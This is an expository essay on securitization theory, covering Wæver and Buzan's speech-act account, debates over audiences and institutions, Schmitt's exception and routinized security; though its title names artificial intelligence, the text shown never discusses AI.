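# Securitization Theory and Whether Institutions Can Reverse It, with Artificial Intelligence as the Test

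## What securitization means and where the idea came from

Securitization theory explains how a public problem becomes a matter of security. Its main claim is that this process, called *securitization*, is political. Someone with authority presents the problem as a threat to the survival of something people value, and when others accept this, their acceptance allows steps that the usual rules would forbid. (The term is unrelated to securitization in finance, which means turning loans into tradeable assets.) Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, two scholars of international relations, developed the theory with colleagues at a peace research institute in Copenhagen in the late 1980s and 1990s, during a dispute over the word "security". Other scholars call them the Copenhagen School because of where they worked.

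### The quarrel over "security"

For most of the Cold War, security scholars studied war. As late as 1991, the American scholar Stephen Walt defined the field as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force". Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka quote him in *'Securitization' revisited* (2016) to illustrate the realist view in international relations that threats exist objectively and force is the answer to them.

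Others had argued for a wider definition of security for years. Richard Ullman in 1983 and Jessica Tuchman Mathews in 1989 each published an article called "Redefining Security". The peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg went much further and tied security to four human needs (survival, development, freedom and identity). The second edition of Buzan's *People, States and Fear* (1991) described five sectors in which insecurity can arise (military, political, societal, economic and environmental). After the Cold War ended, widening was no longer a dissident cause. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver points to a special issue on the non-military side of strategy published in late 1989 by *Survival*, a journal that reliably reflected mainstream Western thinking. He suspected that strategists who had lost their old enemy were looking for new threats partly to stay relevant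 and employed.

Wæver agreed with neither camp. In a 1989 working paper, *Security, the Speech Act*, and again in the 1995 chapter, he challenged two beliefs that the wideners had adopted from the traditionalists. One was that a threat exists before anyone talks about it, and the other was that more security is always better. Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter, *Securitization Theory*, traces the whole theory back to this challenge.

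He objected to widening partly because it had no stopping point. If security covers whatever might harm people's welfare, freedom or identity, the word ends up meaning everything that is politically desirable. He also thought that long use had tied "security" to war, defence and the state, so that anyone who calls a problem a security problem is also asking, whether they mean to or not, for the state to lead a defence against an enemy.

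For example, activists were keen to put the environment on the security agenda because the label signals urgency and mobilizes people. But pollution usually has no hostile will behind it, whereas security traditionally concerns one will trying to override another. Richard Moss, whom Wæver quotes, warned that the centralized response that suits an armed attack is wrong for most environmental problems. Looking for threats abroad could also distract a country from its own share of the damage. Wæver leaned towards treating the environment as part of economic policy, where producers and consumers would have to count environmental costs, rather than giving the state emergency powers. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an online explainer on the theory, reports that some critics think the climate crisis is dire enough to deserve the emergency label. Even those critics, though, are now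 debating whether to use the label and what would follow if they did, as Wæver wanted.

So he asked what makes something a security problem, and answered that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". He modeled this on what philosophers call speech acts, utterances that do something merely by being said, such as making a promise, placing a bet or naming a ship. On this account, a minister who says "security" is claiming a special right to use whatever means it takes to block the danger.

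To securitize an issue, a speaker must claim that survival is at stake, not just use urgent language. Wæver took this standard from war, where a state that loses may no longer be able to decide anything else. Taureck (2006), in *Securitization theory and securitization studies*, quotes the Copenhagen School's later formula: "If we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant". A finance minister who calls inflation a serious worry has not met this standard, but a president who says inflation will destroy the republic unless he can rule by decree is at least attempting to securitize it.

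The dangers can still be real. An invading army kills people whatever anyone calls it. The theory is about how a danger comes to justify special powers, and the size of the danger doesn't determine whether it does. Critical Legal Thinking notes that road accidents kill many more people every year than terrorism, yet governments since September 2001 have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war. The comparison is slightly unfair, since terrorists intend harm and careless drivers don't, and on Wæver's own account security language is partly for dealing with hostile intent. But it does show that an issue's death toll doesn't determine whether it is treated as a security matter.

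### The vocabulary

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, gave the theory its full form by combining Buzan's five sectors with Wæver's question about what the word "security" does. In a kind of compromise between the two camps, any subject could become a security issue, as the wideners wanted, but only if someone presented it in the old, demanding form of a threat to survival.

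Most of the terms used below come from this book. The *referent object* is the thing whose survival is supposedly at stake. Often it is the state, but it can be a nation's identity, a religious community, an industry or a species of animal. The *securitizing actor* is whoever makes the claim, usually a government or someone else with standing, though lobbyists and pressure groups can try as well. The claim is a *securitizing move*. The *audience* is the people whose acceptance the actor needs, who may be the general public or other members of the political or military elite. *Exceptional measures* (usually "emergency measures" in the book) are the actions the actor wants permission to take, which would be illegitimate without the claim of emergency, such as secrecy, detention without charge or government by decree.

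The important addition in the 1998 book is the audience. In 1995 Wæver had written as if the word of the elite were enough, but the book counts an issue as securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". This definition separates a securitizing move, which one actor can make alone and about anything, from a securitization, which also requires the audience's acceptance. The book is vague about who the audience is and how an observer could tell that it has accepted, and scholars have argued about both ever since.

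Buzan and his co-authors also placed issues on a scale. A *non-politicized* issue is one that the state does not deal with and the public does not debate. A *politicized* issue is part of public policy, so governments make decisions about it, spend money on it and are criticized for it. A *securitized* issue is one that an actor has successfully presented as a threat to survival, so that decisions about it bypass normal procedures. Issues can move in either direction. Wæver cites Elizabeth Ferris on immigration in Europe, which was moving up the scale in the early 1990s as talk of threats displaced an older view of it as a humanitarian matter or a question for domestic economic policy.

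The middle of the scale is what the literature calls "normal politics". In a democracy, that means making decisions by the usual procedures, open to debate, bargaining and legal challenge. Wæver and Buzan (2020) insist that the theory also works outside democracies, though many readers have concluded otherwise. In *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, a reply to two critics who had called the theory racist, they explain that "normal" means whatever rules held before someone invoked the threat. Where secrecy and the violation of rights are already routine, a ruler doesn't need a security argument to justify them. But every society has some rules, and a ruler who justifies breaking them by pointing to a threat to survival is securitizing too.

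### A move that worked for decades and then failed

Wæver's own best case is communist Eastern Europe, where the same move succeeded again and again until 1989.

Suppose a communist party leadership in the 1970s faces a strike, or a circle of dissidents with friends abroad. In Western Europe, employers, unions and perhaps the police would handle this. Communist governments, however, had much less legitimacy at home, feared threats from below, and saw danger in almost any contact between their citizens and the West. So the leadership, as securitizing actor, announces that the strikers endanger the socialist order. The socialist order is the referent object, and the announcement is the securitizing move. The audience is mainly the party's inner circle and the people who run the police and the army, since they, far more than the public, have to believe in the cause enough to act on it. They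 do, and exceptional measures follow, including repression at home and, in the extreme, tanks from an allied country.

Wæver's chapter has no separate term for the audience, but his account of how these regimes survived a crisis depends on having one. A new leader replaced the old one and called for order to be restored, and the elite united behind him. It hardly mattered whether what he said was true, because his authority came from his position.

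In 1989 the communist regimes of Eastern Europe could still invoke security, and they still had the police. Wæver doesn't think economic failure alone explains their collapse, since they had lacked legitimacy for a long time without falling. In his account, the elite had stopped believing in the system, and when the final crisis came, none of its members wanted to step forward and call for order.

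Suppose one general secretary had made the call anyway and his commanders had stayed at home. He would have made a securitizing move with the same referent object and the same demand for force as his predecessors, but it would not have produced securitization, because the people he needed did not accept it. Wæver treats what actually happened as a failure of this kind, although in fact nobody dared to make the call. In both cases, securitization failed because the claim no longer persuaded the people who had to act on it.

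This example covers one region, and the theory's inventor interpreted it in hindsight. Although Wæver had written early in 1989 that the most interesting thing about a speech act is that it might fail, he admits that the collapse surprised him. The theory helped him describe the collapse well afterward, but not predict it.

It also helped Wæver think about how a securitizing move can hurt the actor who makes it. He compares the move to raising the bet in a card game, because the actor turns one concrete issue into a test of its whole authority. A government usually loses some prestige by resorting to such a move even when it succeeds, and a failure invites doubts about whether it can keep governing. He observes that small states understand this well and often avoid calling something a security problem when they could do nothing about it, as Finland did in its dealings with the Soviet Union.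 After 1989 the damage spread beyond the fallen regimes, and for a time it was very hard, in the West as well as the East, to justify any policy by appealing to national or European security.

The threshold for a successful securitization is less clear than the Eastern European example suggests. Taureck lists three components from the 1998 book: a threat to survival, emergency action, and an effect on relations with others once the actor has broken free of the rules. But Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka quote a looser passage from the same book, in which the claim only has to gain enough resonance to create a "platform" from which emergency measures could be legitimate. A government that has won over its audience but not yet used any special powers has achieved securitization by the looser standard but not by the stricter one.

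The looser reading is more useful for asking whether institutions can interfere, because it leaves time between people accepting that an emergency exists and the government acting on it. During that time, somebody may agree about the threat but refuse the measures.

The Copenhagen School generally sees security as a failure to deal with an issue by ordinary means. In the abstract it prefers *desecuritization*, moving the issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics, although a particular danger may sometimes justify the security claim. Wæver's account of Eastern Europe in 1989 offers little help with how to desecuritize an issue, and courts and parliaments play no part in it. The security claim stopped working there because the people who had always made it lost confidence in themselves after forty years, which a society cannot arrange. If those in power can move an issue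 into emergency treatment by calling it a threat, what can stop them, or return the issue to ordinary politics once they have succeeded?

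## The speech act and the audience that must accept it

Whether anything can stop a securitizing move depends partly on what sort of act it is. Wæver took his answer from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin (1911–1960), whose classification of the things people do with speech is now almost canonical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012). Much of the argument over securitization theory is about which part of his classification applies.

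### Doing things with words

Austin's *How To Do Things with Words* collects sentences that look like statements but perform actions instead. Philosophers had long assumed that to say something is to state something, truly or falsely. A woman who breaks a bottle against a hull and says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" is naming the ship rather than describing the naming. A man who writes in his will that he bequeaths his watch to his brother is giving the watch away. Austin called such utterances *performatives* and thought that lawyers in particular should recognize them. He had heard that American courts, which exclude most second-hand reports of speech as hearsay, would admit a report of a performative because it is evidence of something a person did.

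Words alone are rarely enough to perform an act. In Austin's examples, the person who names a ship must have been chosen to do so, and a man with a living wife cannot marry someone else by reciting the vows. An offer to bet sixpence on tomorrow's rain does not become a bet until the other person says "Done" or something like it. Of these examples, the bet is closest to securitization as Buzan and his co-authors defined it in 1998, since a securitizing move also fails unless an audience accepts it.

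Austin also classified the ways these acts go wrong. An act *misfires* if no accepted procedure for it exists, if the wrong person attempts it, or if the people taking part botch the procedure or leave it unfinished. A misfire is void, although the speaker may still have done something else, as a married man who goes through a second wedding commits bigamy. Someone who makes a promise he doesn't intend to keep abuses the procedure, but he has still promised.

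If the constitution lets only parliament declare an emergency, a president's declaration misfires and he gains no powers. If the constitution lets the president declare one, the uncomfortable result is that his declaration takes effect even if he lies about the danger, unless the law makes good faith a condition. The emergency then lasts until someone with the authority to end it does so.

Austin distinguished what people do *in* saying something from what they do *by* saying it. When a speaker tells a man "I will shoot you", the threat is an *illocution* and the alarm it causes is a *perlocution*. Illocutions depend on convention, so English has formulas for most of them, such as "I warn you that" or "I protest". Nobody can convince a listener with the words "I convince you that", because convincing is a perlocution and depends on how the listener responds.

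An illocution needs what Austin called *uptake*, which means that the listener must hear it and understand what kind of act it is. A lookout who shouts a warning that nobody hears, or that everyone takes for a joke, has not warned anyone. But listeners can understand a warning without believing it. Austin remarked that a judge should be able to tell from the words which illocution a speaker had performed, but not which perlocution he had achieved.

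When a minister tells parliament that a separatist movement will break up the country within months unless the army is allowed to detain its members without charge, he is claiming a special right for the government. His speech may also frighten the public, rally his party or make him look ridiculous. Wæver located securitization in the claim itself, while many of his critics have looked for it in effects such as public fear and party support.

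### What helps a claim succeed

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde adapted Austin's rules into three *facilitating conditions* that affect a securitizing move's chances of success. One is that the speaker must follow the "grammar of security" by telling a story in which something threatens the survival of the referent object, a point of no return is approaching, and there is a way out if the audience allows it. The minister's story has all three elements: the breakup of the country, the few months remaining, and the power to detain. Parliament could send the problem to a committee if the story had no point of no return, and it would have nothing to grant if the story offered no way out.

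Another condition is the speaker's authority, the standing that makes an audience likely to accept what he says. Holding office usually helps, but a trusted retired general may have more authority than a junior minister. The remaining condition is the nature of the threat. A government that points to foreign tanks near the border has an advantage over one that points to a trade deficit, because most people already associate tanks with invasion.

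The 1998 book refers to "features of the alleged threats". Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, objected that this wording gives objective danger a causal role in a theory that was meant to do without it. Wæver later explained that he meant whatever people generally hold to be threatening. That makes the theory more consistent, but the original wording is arguably more useful for institutions, because a judge who asks a minister for evidence wants to know whether the threat is real.

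The phrase "facilitating conditions" also covers both requirements and advantages. Juha Vuori, a Finnish scholar who has applied the theory mostly to China, separates them in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (2025). He uses *felicity conditions* only for what an utterance needs in order to count as the act, and treats the rest as factors that help or hinder it. By this division the plot is a requirement, because a speech that names no threat to survival is not a securitizing move. A frightening history helps the move but is not required.

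A speaker's authority can help persuade an audience, or it can be required for the speech act to count at all. A columnist's reputation helps her readers believe her, while a president's legal authority determines whether his emergency decree is valid. A student with neither can still make a well-formed securitizing move, but it may persuade nobody.

### Convention or persuasion

Politicians who talk about security are usually trying to persuade people. *The Three Faces of Securitization*, a 2005 article by Thierry Balzacq, builds on this point and argues that Wæver reduced securitization to what the speaker does and left the audience no role. In Balzacq's alternative, as Vuori summarizes it, speakers use security language strategically, and the outcome depends on the circumstances, the fears and habits of mind that listeners bring, and how much power speaker and listener each have. This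 makes securitization resemble a political campaign, whereas Wæver's version is closer to a ceremony. Wæver's own account of Eastern Europe in 1989, where invoking security stopped working once the elite lost faith in it, tends to support Balzacq.

Stritzel argued that the Copenhagen School combined two different theories. In one, the utterance has a force of its own. Wæver drew this idea from the philosophers Jacques Derrida and Judith Butler, who held that speech is not bound by its setting. Butler added that speech can create the speaker's authority. In the other theory, securitization is a social process in which people who already hold positions negotiate over what counts as a threat. Stritzel found both theories on a single page of the 1998 book, which describes the building of a shared understanding and then calls "the utterance itself" the act.

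It is hard to treat the utterance as the securitizing act and also require the audience to accept it, because if the utterance is enough, the audience is unnecessary, and if the audience decides, the utterance is only a proposal. The book also describes some people as generally accepted voices of security, and the more a reader emphasizes this, the less free the audience seems. Stritzel asked how the model would work if the speaker were a dictator, whose listeners may go along out of fear. Their silence would look the same as agreement.

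Stritzel sided with the social process. He proposed studying the words together with the existing stories they draw on and the position of the person who uses them. His example is organized crime in the United States, which officials built up into a national threat between the early 1950s and the late 1960s. They could draw on Sicilian tales of honour and violence, memories of Prohibition, a moralizing suspicion of New York and Chicago as sinful cities, and Hollywood's gangster with his Thompson gun and Italian accent. For much of this period the main securitizing actor, the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, worked in the background by controlling information. Anyone looking for one decisive speech would have missed most of this. But this is a single successful campaign, and without a similar one that failed, it is hard to tell how much each element mattered.

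Wæver answers this kind of criticism by arguing that a full account of the context would turn into a map of everyone's dealings with everyone else, in which causes would replace choices and nobody would be responsible for calling something a threat. Vuori sides with him but concedes more to the critics, accepting that context is part of every speech act. He uses a formula from the American philosopher John Searle, "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a separatist movement (X) counts as a security matter (Y) in a country where certain people can give it that status (C), and the new status brings rights and duties that nobody had before.

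Vuori contrasts deterrence with a declaration of war. Deterrence depends on how the enemy reacts, so no form of words can deter by convention. A declaration of war changes the legal position of both countries as soon as the right person makes it. He thinks some securitizations are like the declaration, and that critics who explain them through feelings and persuasion have merged two things that require different evidence. A researcher can learn from the act which right the speaker claimed, but has to study the listeners to find out whether the speech frightened anyone.

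For Vuori, then, a change in behaviour cannot be the test of whether securitization has happened. Nicole Jackson, who studied the trafficking of people and drugs in Central Asia, suggested treating a change in policy as the sign. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka object in *‘Securitization’ revisited* that policy changes by degrees, so someone would still have to decide how much change is enough. Vuori would add that a government can acquire the special status for an issue and then use it badly, or not at all.

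Vuori's separation works best where the law prescribes a form. He concedes that securitization by a single act is unusual and needs strong codification, as in a declaration of war. The separation helps less with the American gangsters, whom no official turned into a national threat by any recognized procedure. Vuori also accepts that the new rights work only when others recognize them, which restores much of the importance that Balzacq wanted the audience to have.

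The quarrel does expose an ambiguity in the word "accept", which can mean either believing a claim or granting what the speaker asks for. A disciplined parliamentary majority may grant a power without much belief in the claim, while a terrified crowd may believe the claim but have no power to grant. Balzacq's 2005 article already drew a similar distinction between the *moral support* that a securitizing actor may win from the public and the *formal support* of a body that can authorize the policy.

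### Claims without speeches, and people without a voice

In *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, McDonald (2008) accepts that the theory is useful but objects to treating it as a full account of how people come to see something as a security matter. One of his complaints is that it focuses almost entirely on what leaders say. People also learn what to fear from pictures, and he cites work on the television images of 11 September 2001 and on the cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad that a Danish newspaper published in 2005. He also mentions the Paris School, whose members study the routine work of police and border officials. He admits that pictures fit the theory awkwardly, since their meaning is open to interpretation and the people who publish them are seldom asking for emergency powers.

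McDonald also doubts that securitization happens at a particular moment. His example is the British government's case against Saddam Hussein's weapons programme. Securitization might have occurred when Tony Blair presented the programme to the public as an imminent danger, when Parliament voted on sending troops, or when the troops went in, and the Copenhagen School's writings offer some support for each date. Immigration in Europe may have been securitized without any such moment, as the police and the military took on more of the work of managing it over many years and the idea that immigrants were a danger became institutionalized.

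McDonald also questions the assumption that security talk is always about threats. In the 1990s, the Turkish state justified abuses of its Kurdish population on security grounds, and Amnesty International campaigned against them with a publication titled *Turkey: No Security Without Human Rights*. Amnesty was arguing about what security means, not just asking the government to stop using the word. McDonald thinks the Copenhagen School has trouble accounting for such campaigns, because it allows only for making something a security issue or ending its treatment as one.

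Vuori's reply on context is that a model for use in many countries can't list the particular circumstances of each, so the person applying it has to supply them. This is a fair defence of a model, though it leaves the hardest part of the work to the user. A narrow model even has an advantage for asking what institutions can refuse, because a court can rule on a decree but not on twenty years of films and news pictures. But the judges will also have seen those films by the time the decree arrives, which may affect how they rule.

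In 2000, Lene Hansen of the University of Copenhagen raised a harder problem, which is that some people in mortal danger cannot say so. In one of her examples, honour killings, a woman whose relatives may kill her for bringing shame on the family could provoke them by asking for protection. A researcher who studies security by collecting speeches will find none from her and may conclude that there was no security issue. Hansen concludes, in a passage McDonald quotes, that if security is a speech act it is also "deeply implicated in the production of silence".

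Sarah Bertrand extended the argument in 2018 in *Can the Subaltern Securitize?*, whose title adapts Gayatri Spivak's question about whether the most powerless people under colonial rule can speak. Bertrand also considers people who do speak, but who may be ignored or whose listeners may not treat their words as a claim about security. In Austin's terms, their words get no uptake. This is worse than having a claim refused, because a refusal shows that someone understood it.

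The Copenhagen School anticipated some of this. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde warned in 1998 that a focus on the acting side could end up "privileging the powerful" and pushing the audience to the margins. McDonald cites this passage but notes that they did little to fix the problem. A defender can also say that the theory should reflect who holds power. If the claims of the powerless fail more often, describing that injustice does not mean approving of it. And on the view that Wæver took from Butler, a speaker without standing may sometimes acquire it by speaking.

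These are reasonable replies to the charge of favouring the powerful, but they don't help a researcher detect a claim that nobody dared to make. Some institutions do a little better. A court, for example, may have to answer a petition from a prisoner whom no minister would meet. But the prisoner first needs to know that the court exists and be able to reach it without making things worse, which may be impossible in Hansen's example.

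Alison Howell and Melanie Richter-Montpetit went much further in *Is Securitization Theory Racist?* (2020), arguing that the theory is racist. They read its idea of ordinary politics as an idealized picture of civilized Europe, set against a disorder associated with Africa and with Black people. In their view, the theory obscures the everyday violence of colonial and racial rule by treating it as normal. Wæver and Buzan replied the same year that the critics had misread them, relied on fragments taken out of context, and mistaken the word "normal" for praise.

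Their neutral definition of the word doesn't remove a practical worry behind the charge. If the police can already search and detain members of a minority under everyday rules, returning an issue to ordinary politics will do little to help them.

### Which audience matters

Security scholar Michael Williams called the Copenhagen School's concept of the audience "radically underdeveloped", and Wæver has agreed that it needs to be better defined and probably subdivided.

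Mark Salter distinguished popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings in a 2008 study of the Canadian Air Transport Security Authority, which screens air passengers. He drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to theatre. Each setting has its own audience with its own expectations, so a speech that persuades one audience may seem foolish to another. If a government proposes body scanners in airports, for example, travellers want to feel safe and still catch their flights, while ministers think about who will be blamed if a bomb gets through. Officials ask whether the scanners will work with the staff they have, and physicists ask how often the scanners miss a threat.

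Salter's settings do not include the courtroom, where judges ask which law gives an official the power, what evidence he has, and in many countries whether a milder measure would have been enough. Austin's remark about the judge is useful here, although he was making a point about language. A court can determine what power a minister claimed and whether he was entitled to claim it without measuring how many people he frightened, so it can refuse a claim that most of the public believes.

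Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka object in *'Securitization' revisited* that Salter does not connect his settings, which makes it hard to follow a policy from one to the next. Sarah Léonard and Christian Kaunert tried to fix this by borrowing from the American political scientist John Kingdon. In Kingdon's account, a new policy gets its chance when three separate "streams" come together: a problem that people recognize, a workable solution, and a favourable political climate. Each stream has its own audience, and these audiences influence one another. Specialists who doubt the solution can delay a measure that voters demand, and frightened voters can make politicians impatient with the specialists.

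A few of these listeners, the *empowering audience*, can give consent that changes what the government may lawfully do. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka use "enabling audience" for the people who ultimately give the securitizing actor, or some other authority, the power to act. Vuori uses "enabling" in nearly the opposite sense, for the audience that gives moral support, which is a good reason to avoid the word. Wertman and Kaunert make a similar distinction between political and legal audiences. Vuori connects the difference between audiences to the dispute about illocution, since moral support is mostly a matter of persuasion, while only certain bodies can change anyone's rights and duties.

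Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 shows that a government can win formal support without moral support. According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Blair did not win the moral support of the public, but he won the vote in Parliament, and the invasion went ahead. He could legally have gone to war without the vote, because in Britain ministers exercise that power on behalf of the Crown. By asking, Blair made Parliament the empowering audience in practice, and a refusal would have been extremely hard to defy. An empowering audience can therefore arise from political custom or a government's own choice as well as from law.

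The Iraq vote is also a reason not to expect too much of formal bodies, since the legislature was easier to persuade than the public. A government with a party majority and secret intelligence that most members cannot check has a strong position in any parliament. If the intelligence later turns out to be wrong, as it did about Iraq's weapons, people tend to doubt the next claim more. Vuori observes that listeners presume a speaker is sincere until they have a reason for doubt, and that they can come to expect insincerity from a speaker who has been insincere before. This gives a legislature some protection in the long run, but not against the claim it is currently considering.

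A formal grant of powers does not always amount to acceptance. Austin allowed that a person who does something under duress may not exactly be doing it. A parliament that votes with soldiers in the gallery looks like an empowering audience but has no real power to refuse. The same is true of a court whose judges the president can dismiss at will. To make a difference, an institution needs the legal power to withhold what the government asks for and enough independence to use that power when the government insists.

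The empowering audience varies with the law and the stage of events. A legislature usually decides beforehand, so it can refuse the power or attach conditions such as an expiry date. Courts mostly act later, and may accept that a threat exists but still cut back the response, as British judges did with control orders, the restrictions that ministers placed on terrorism suspects without a criminal trial. Specialists generally only advise, but if a statute allows a quarantine only after a health officer has certified an outbreak, that certification is part of the grant of power, and the officer can delay the cabinet by withholding it.

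Vuori mentions in passing that a marriage can end by divorce or by annulment, and the comparison suits emergency powers well. When a legislature repeals an emergency law, the effect is like a divorce. The powers cease, but what officials did under them usually stays lawful. A court that finds the minister never had the power is doing something closer to an annulment. It treats his declaration as one of Austin's misfires, and the people he detained may be able to sue him for the whole of their detention.

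It is hard to say how often such bodies refuse. *'Securitization' revisited* points out that researchers have mostly studied securitizations that succeeded, so few studies cover cases in which an audience turned a claim down. Buzan and Wæver concluded that the relevant audiences are very hard, perhaps impossible, to identify for claims made on behalf of all humanity, which they call *macrosecuritizations*. There is no parliament of humanity to vote on such a claim, but the people who make it still need money, laws or soldiers, and for those they have to ask particular governments, which answer to their own parliaments and courts.

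Sometimes a government needs no new approval because a power the legislature granted years ago, perhaps for another purpose, already covers what officials want to do. Border guards and intelligence analysts can then treat people as threats in their routine work, and there is no securitizing move for an audience to refuse.

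## Emergency, routine and risk

Routine work of this kind has no obvious place on the scale from ordinary politics to securitization. A traveller searched by a border guard under a ten-year-old statute may be treated no better than one searched under an emergency decree. Where such work belongs on the scale matters because nobody can return an issue to ordinary politics without some idea of when it left.

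### How much has to happen

Buzan and colleagues gave two standards for successful securitization a page apart. The looser one requires a "platform" from which a government could justify emergency measures, and the stricter one requires the measures themselves. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, reconciles them by treating them as stages. In her reading, an actor makes a securitizing move, securitization exists once the audience accepts the threat, and it succeeds when somebody takes extraordinary measures. This departs a little from the original text, which also leaves it to the audience to decide whether a securitization has succeeded.

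The looser standard makes failures hard to find. Suppose a health minister convinces parliament that a new influenza could destroy the country, but the outbreak fades before he closes a single school. A neighboring country's parliament dismisses the same warning. Neither country adopts an emergency measure. Bright (2012), in *Securitization, Terror and Control*, points out that by this standard a success without a policy looks just like a failure. Transcripts of the two debates might help tell them apart, but Salter (2011), in *When securitization fails*, thinks "resonance" with an audience is too unstable to judge. Relying on it tempts researchers to argue about what a government could have done but didn't.

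Salter asks four questions instead: whether people treat the issue as a matter for political debate, whether they accept that the threat endangers survival, whether they accept the proposed solution, and whether the actor gets new or emergency powers. He expects ministers, technical officials, scientists and the public to give different answers. After September 2001, for instance, the American public accepted that al-Qaeda threatened its way of life and that the government should take an emergency role in airport security. But airlines, privacy experts and some government officials, among others, criticized how the new Transportation Security Administration screened passengers.

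Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon plan to search public and private records for signs of terrorism, divided these groups more sharply. Scientists and officials in the Defense Department and the National Security Agency supported it, but the public rejected it. Congress cut off its funding in 2003, although some of the research continued in the intelligence agencies.

An institution that wants to narrow a securitizing move has already conceded the threat and can contest only the solution and the powers, so Salter's last two questions matter most to it. He also recognizes that claims can be distorted unintentionally. The intelligence reports on Iraq's weapons lost their qualifications as they passed from analysts to politicians and then to the public. A legislature may therefore be responding to a simpler and more frightening claim than the one the experts made.

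Salter's test requires new powers, though, so it misses securitization that continues through old ones. Egypt's government kept a state of emergency in force from 1981 until 2012. His test would detect securitization only at the start, while the police went on using the powers.

Floyd would loosen the standard differently. For her, securitization succeeds when a speaker identifies a threat, the speaker or someone acting on the speaker's instructions then behaves differently, and the speaker justifies the change by pointing to that threat. She drops the audience and the requirement that survival be at stake, because she thinks scholars should not impose their own idea of security on the people who practise it. Her definition covers much security policy that the 1998 definition misses. But it would also include a mayor who plants trees against heatwaves and calls it a security policy, though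 a court or later government would have nothing to reverse. For studying reversal, it is more useful to keep the audience in the definition and treat new powers as evidence of how far a securitization has gone.

### Schmitt and the exception

For Carl Schmitt, "outside ordinary politics" could mean outside the law. Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, the situation in which ordinary law stops applying. He also reduced politics to telling friends from enemies. In 2003 Michael Williams argued that the Copenhagen School's theory inherits much of Schmitt's thinking, since a leader who names a mortal danger is no longer bound by the usual rules.

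Schmitt's sovereign doesn't need anyone's consent, while Buzan and his co-authors make securitization depend on an audience. Bright finds the closest fit in constitutions that let one person suspend the legal order by declaring a danger. A leader with such a power must say the right words but doesn't have to convince anyone. Schmitt's own example was Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution, which allowed the president to suspend certain basic rights and use the army to restore order.

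Even Article 48 gave parliament a formal check, because the president had to withdraw his measures if the Reichstag demanded it. In July 1930 the Reichstag demanded that President Hindenburg withdraw an emergency decree on public finances. He dissolved the Reichstag and then issued a new version of the decree. The Reichstag had the legal right to refuse the decree, but it was not independent enough of the president to enforce its refusal.

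In most constitutional states today, few emergencies look like this. Floyd cites the legal scholar Austin Sarat, who argues that a parliament wanting to override the common law in an emergency must pass new statutes that spell out what the government may do. The rule of law then survives. Floyd concludes that in a liberal democracy the exception means new laws, new emergency powers, or the use of existing security agencies and emergency laws against a problem they have not handled before. The border guard's case would be of the last kind if parliament had written his statute for smugglers and his superiors now used it against asylum seekers.

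Bright adds that governments usually break rules one at a time and for a limited period. Whether anyone can object depends on the rule. If a supreme court enforces it, the court becomes the audience that the government must satisfy, but if the rule already contains an exception for national security, the government more or less authorizes itself. The legislators who draft a privacy law or a police code may therefore decide, years before any emergency, whether an institution will be able to refuse the government.

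Some of the rules are not laws, as Blair's decision to ask Parliament about Iraq showed. Someone who securitizes the environment may want households to consume less, which no law forbids. Paul Roe, one of the scholars Floyd discusses, argues that when a legislature fast-tracks a bill, lawmaking itself becomes part of extraordinary politics. The resulting statute is valid, but members have had little chance to debate it.

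An audience can accept a threat without having chosen which of these rules should give way. Bright observes that many Western governments have proposed a huge variety of counterterrorism measures since 2001, and that audiences who accepted the threat have rejected some of them. This is hard to explain with a theory modelled closely on Schmitt, because Schmitt's sovereign decides both that there is an emergency and what to do about it.

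### Emergency as routine

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde themselves noted that securitization doesn't need constant drama. When a threat persists, a state builds standing bodies to deal with it, and the sense of urgency becomes part of how those bodies work. Their main example is armies. A government doesn't have to argue every year that invasion would be a catastrophe when it asks for a defence budget, because everyone takes that for granted. In the Netherlands, much of which lies below sea level, the word "dykes" likewise conveys urgency without further argument. They call this *institutionalized securitization* and insist that it is still securitization, even though it resembles normal administration.

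*Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (Mees and Surian, 2023) describes how the Netherlands followed the Delta Works of the 1950s with new institutions after its rivers flooded in 1993 and 1995. A new Delta committee began work in 2006. Its work led to a Delta Law, a national flood protection programme, a commissioner to run it, and a fund that secures about 1.25 billion euros a year until 2032. None of this broke the law or silenced the opposition. But the fund makes funding for flood protection more secure than most public spending, and climate change has strengthened the programme's position. The two most important policy documents in the study treat climate change as a wake-up call to speed up the existing programme.

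In *Moving Forward Together*, Bourbeau (2014) explains this staying power as path dependence. At a critical moment, such as a flood or an attack, a country may choose one of several arrangements. The choice then becomes what Bourbeau calls "locked in", or hard to undo, partly because the people who run the arrangement carry their habits into each new situation.

Didier Bigo, a central figure in the Paris School, argues that an issue may become a security matter without any critical moment. Drawing on the French thinkers Michel Foucault and Pierre Bourdieu, he denies that security has to be about survival or urgency. In his account, police officers, border officials and intelligence analysts produce a feeling of insecurity through routine decisions. Suppose an immigration office builds a database to process visa forms faster, the police ask to search it, and an analyst adds a score for how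 suspicious each applicant looks. After a few years the state treats visa applicants as possible dangers, though no minister has made a speech about them. Bigo also thinks these professionals "play with the unease" that people feel about migrants, and encourage it where it doesn't exist, because it confirms their role as protectors.

The Paris School shares much of its vocabulary with securitization theory, but *‘Securitization’ revisited* treats it as a separate approach. Many of its members would say that the line between normal and exceptional politics misleads more than it helps. The Copenhagen School replies that officials can work quietly only because urgency is already built into their jobs. On this view, the database is the same kind of case as the army and the dykes.

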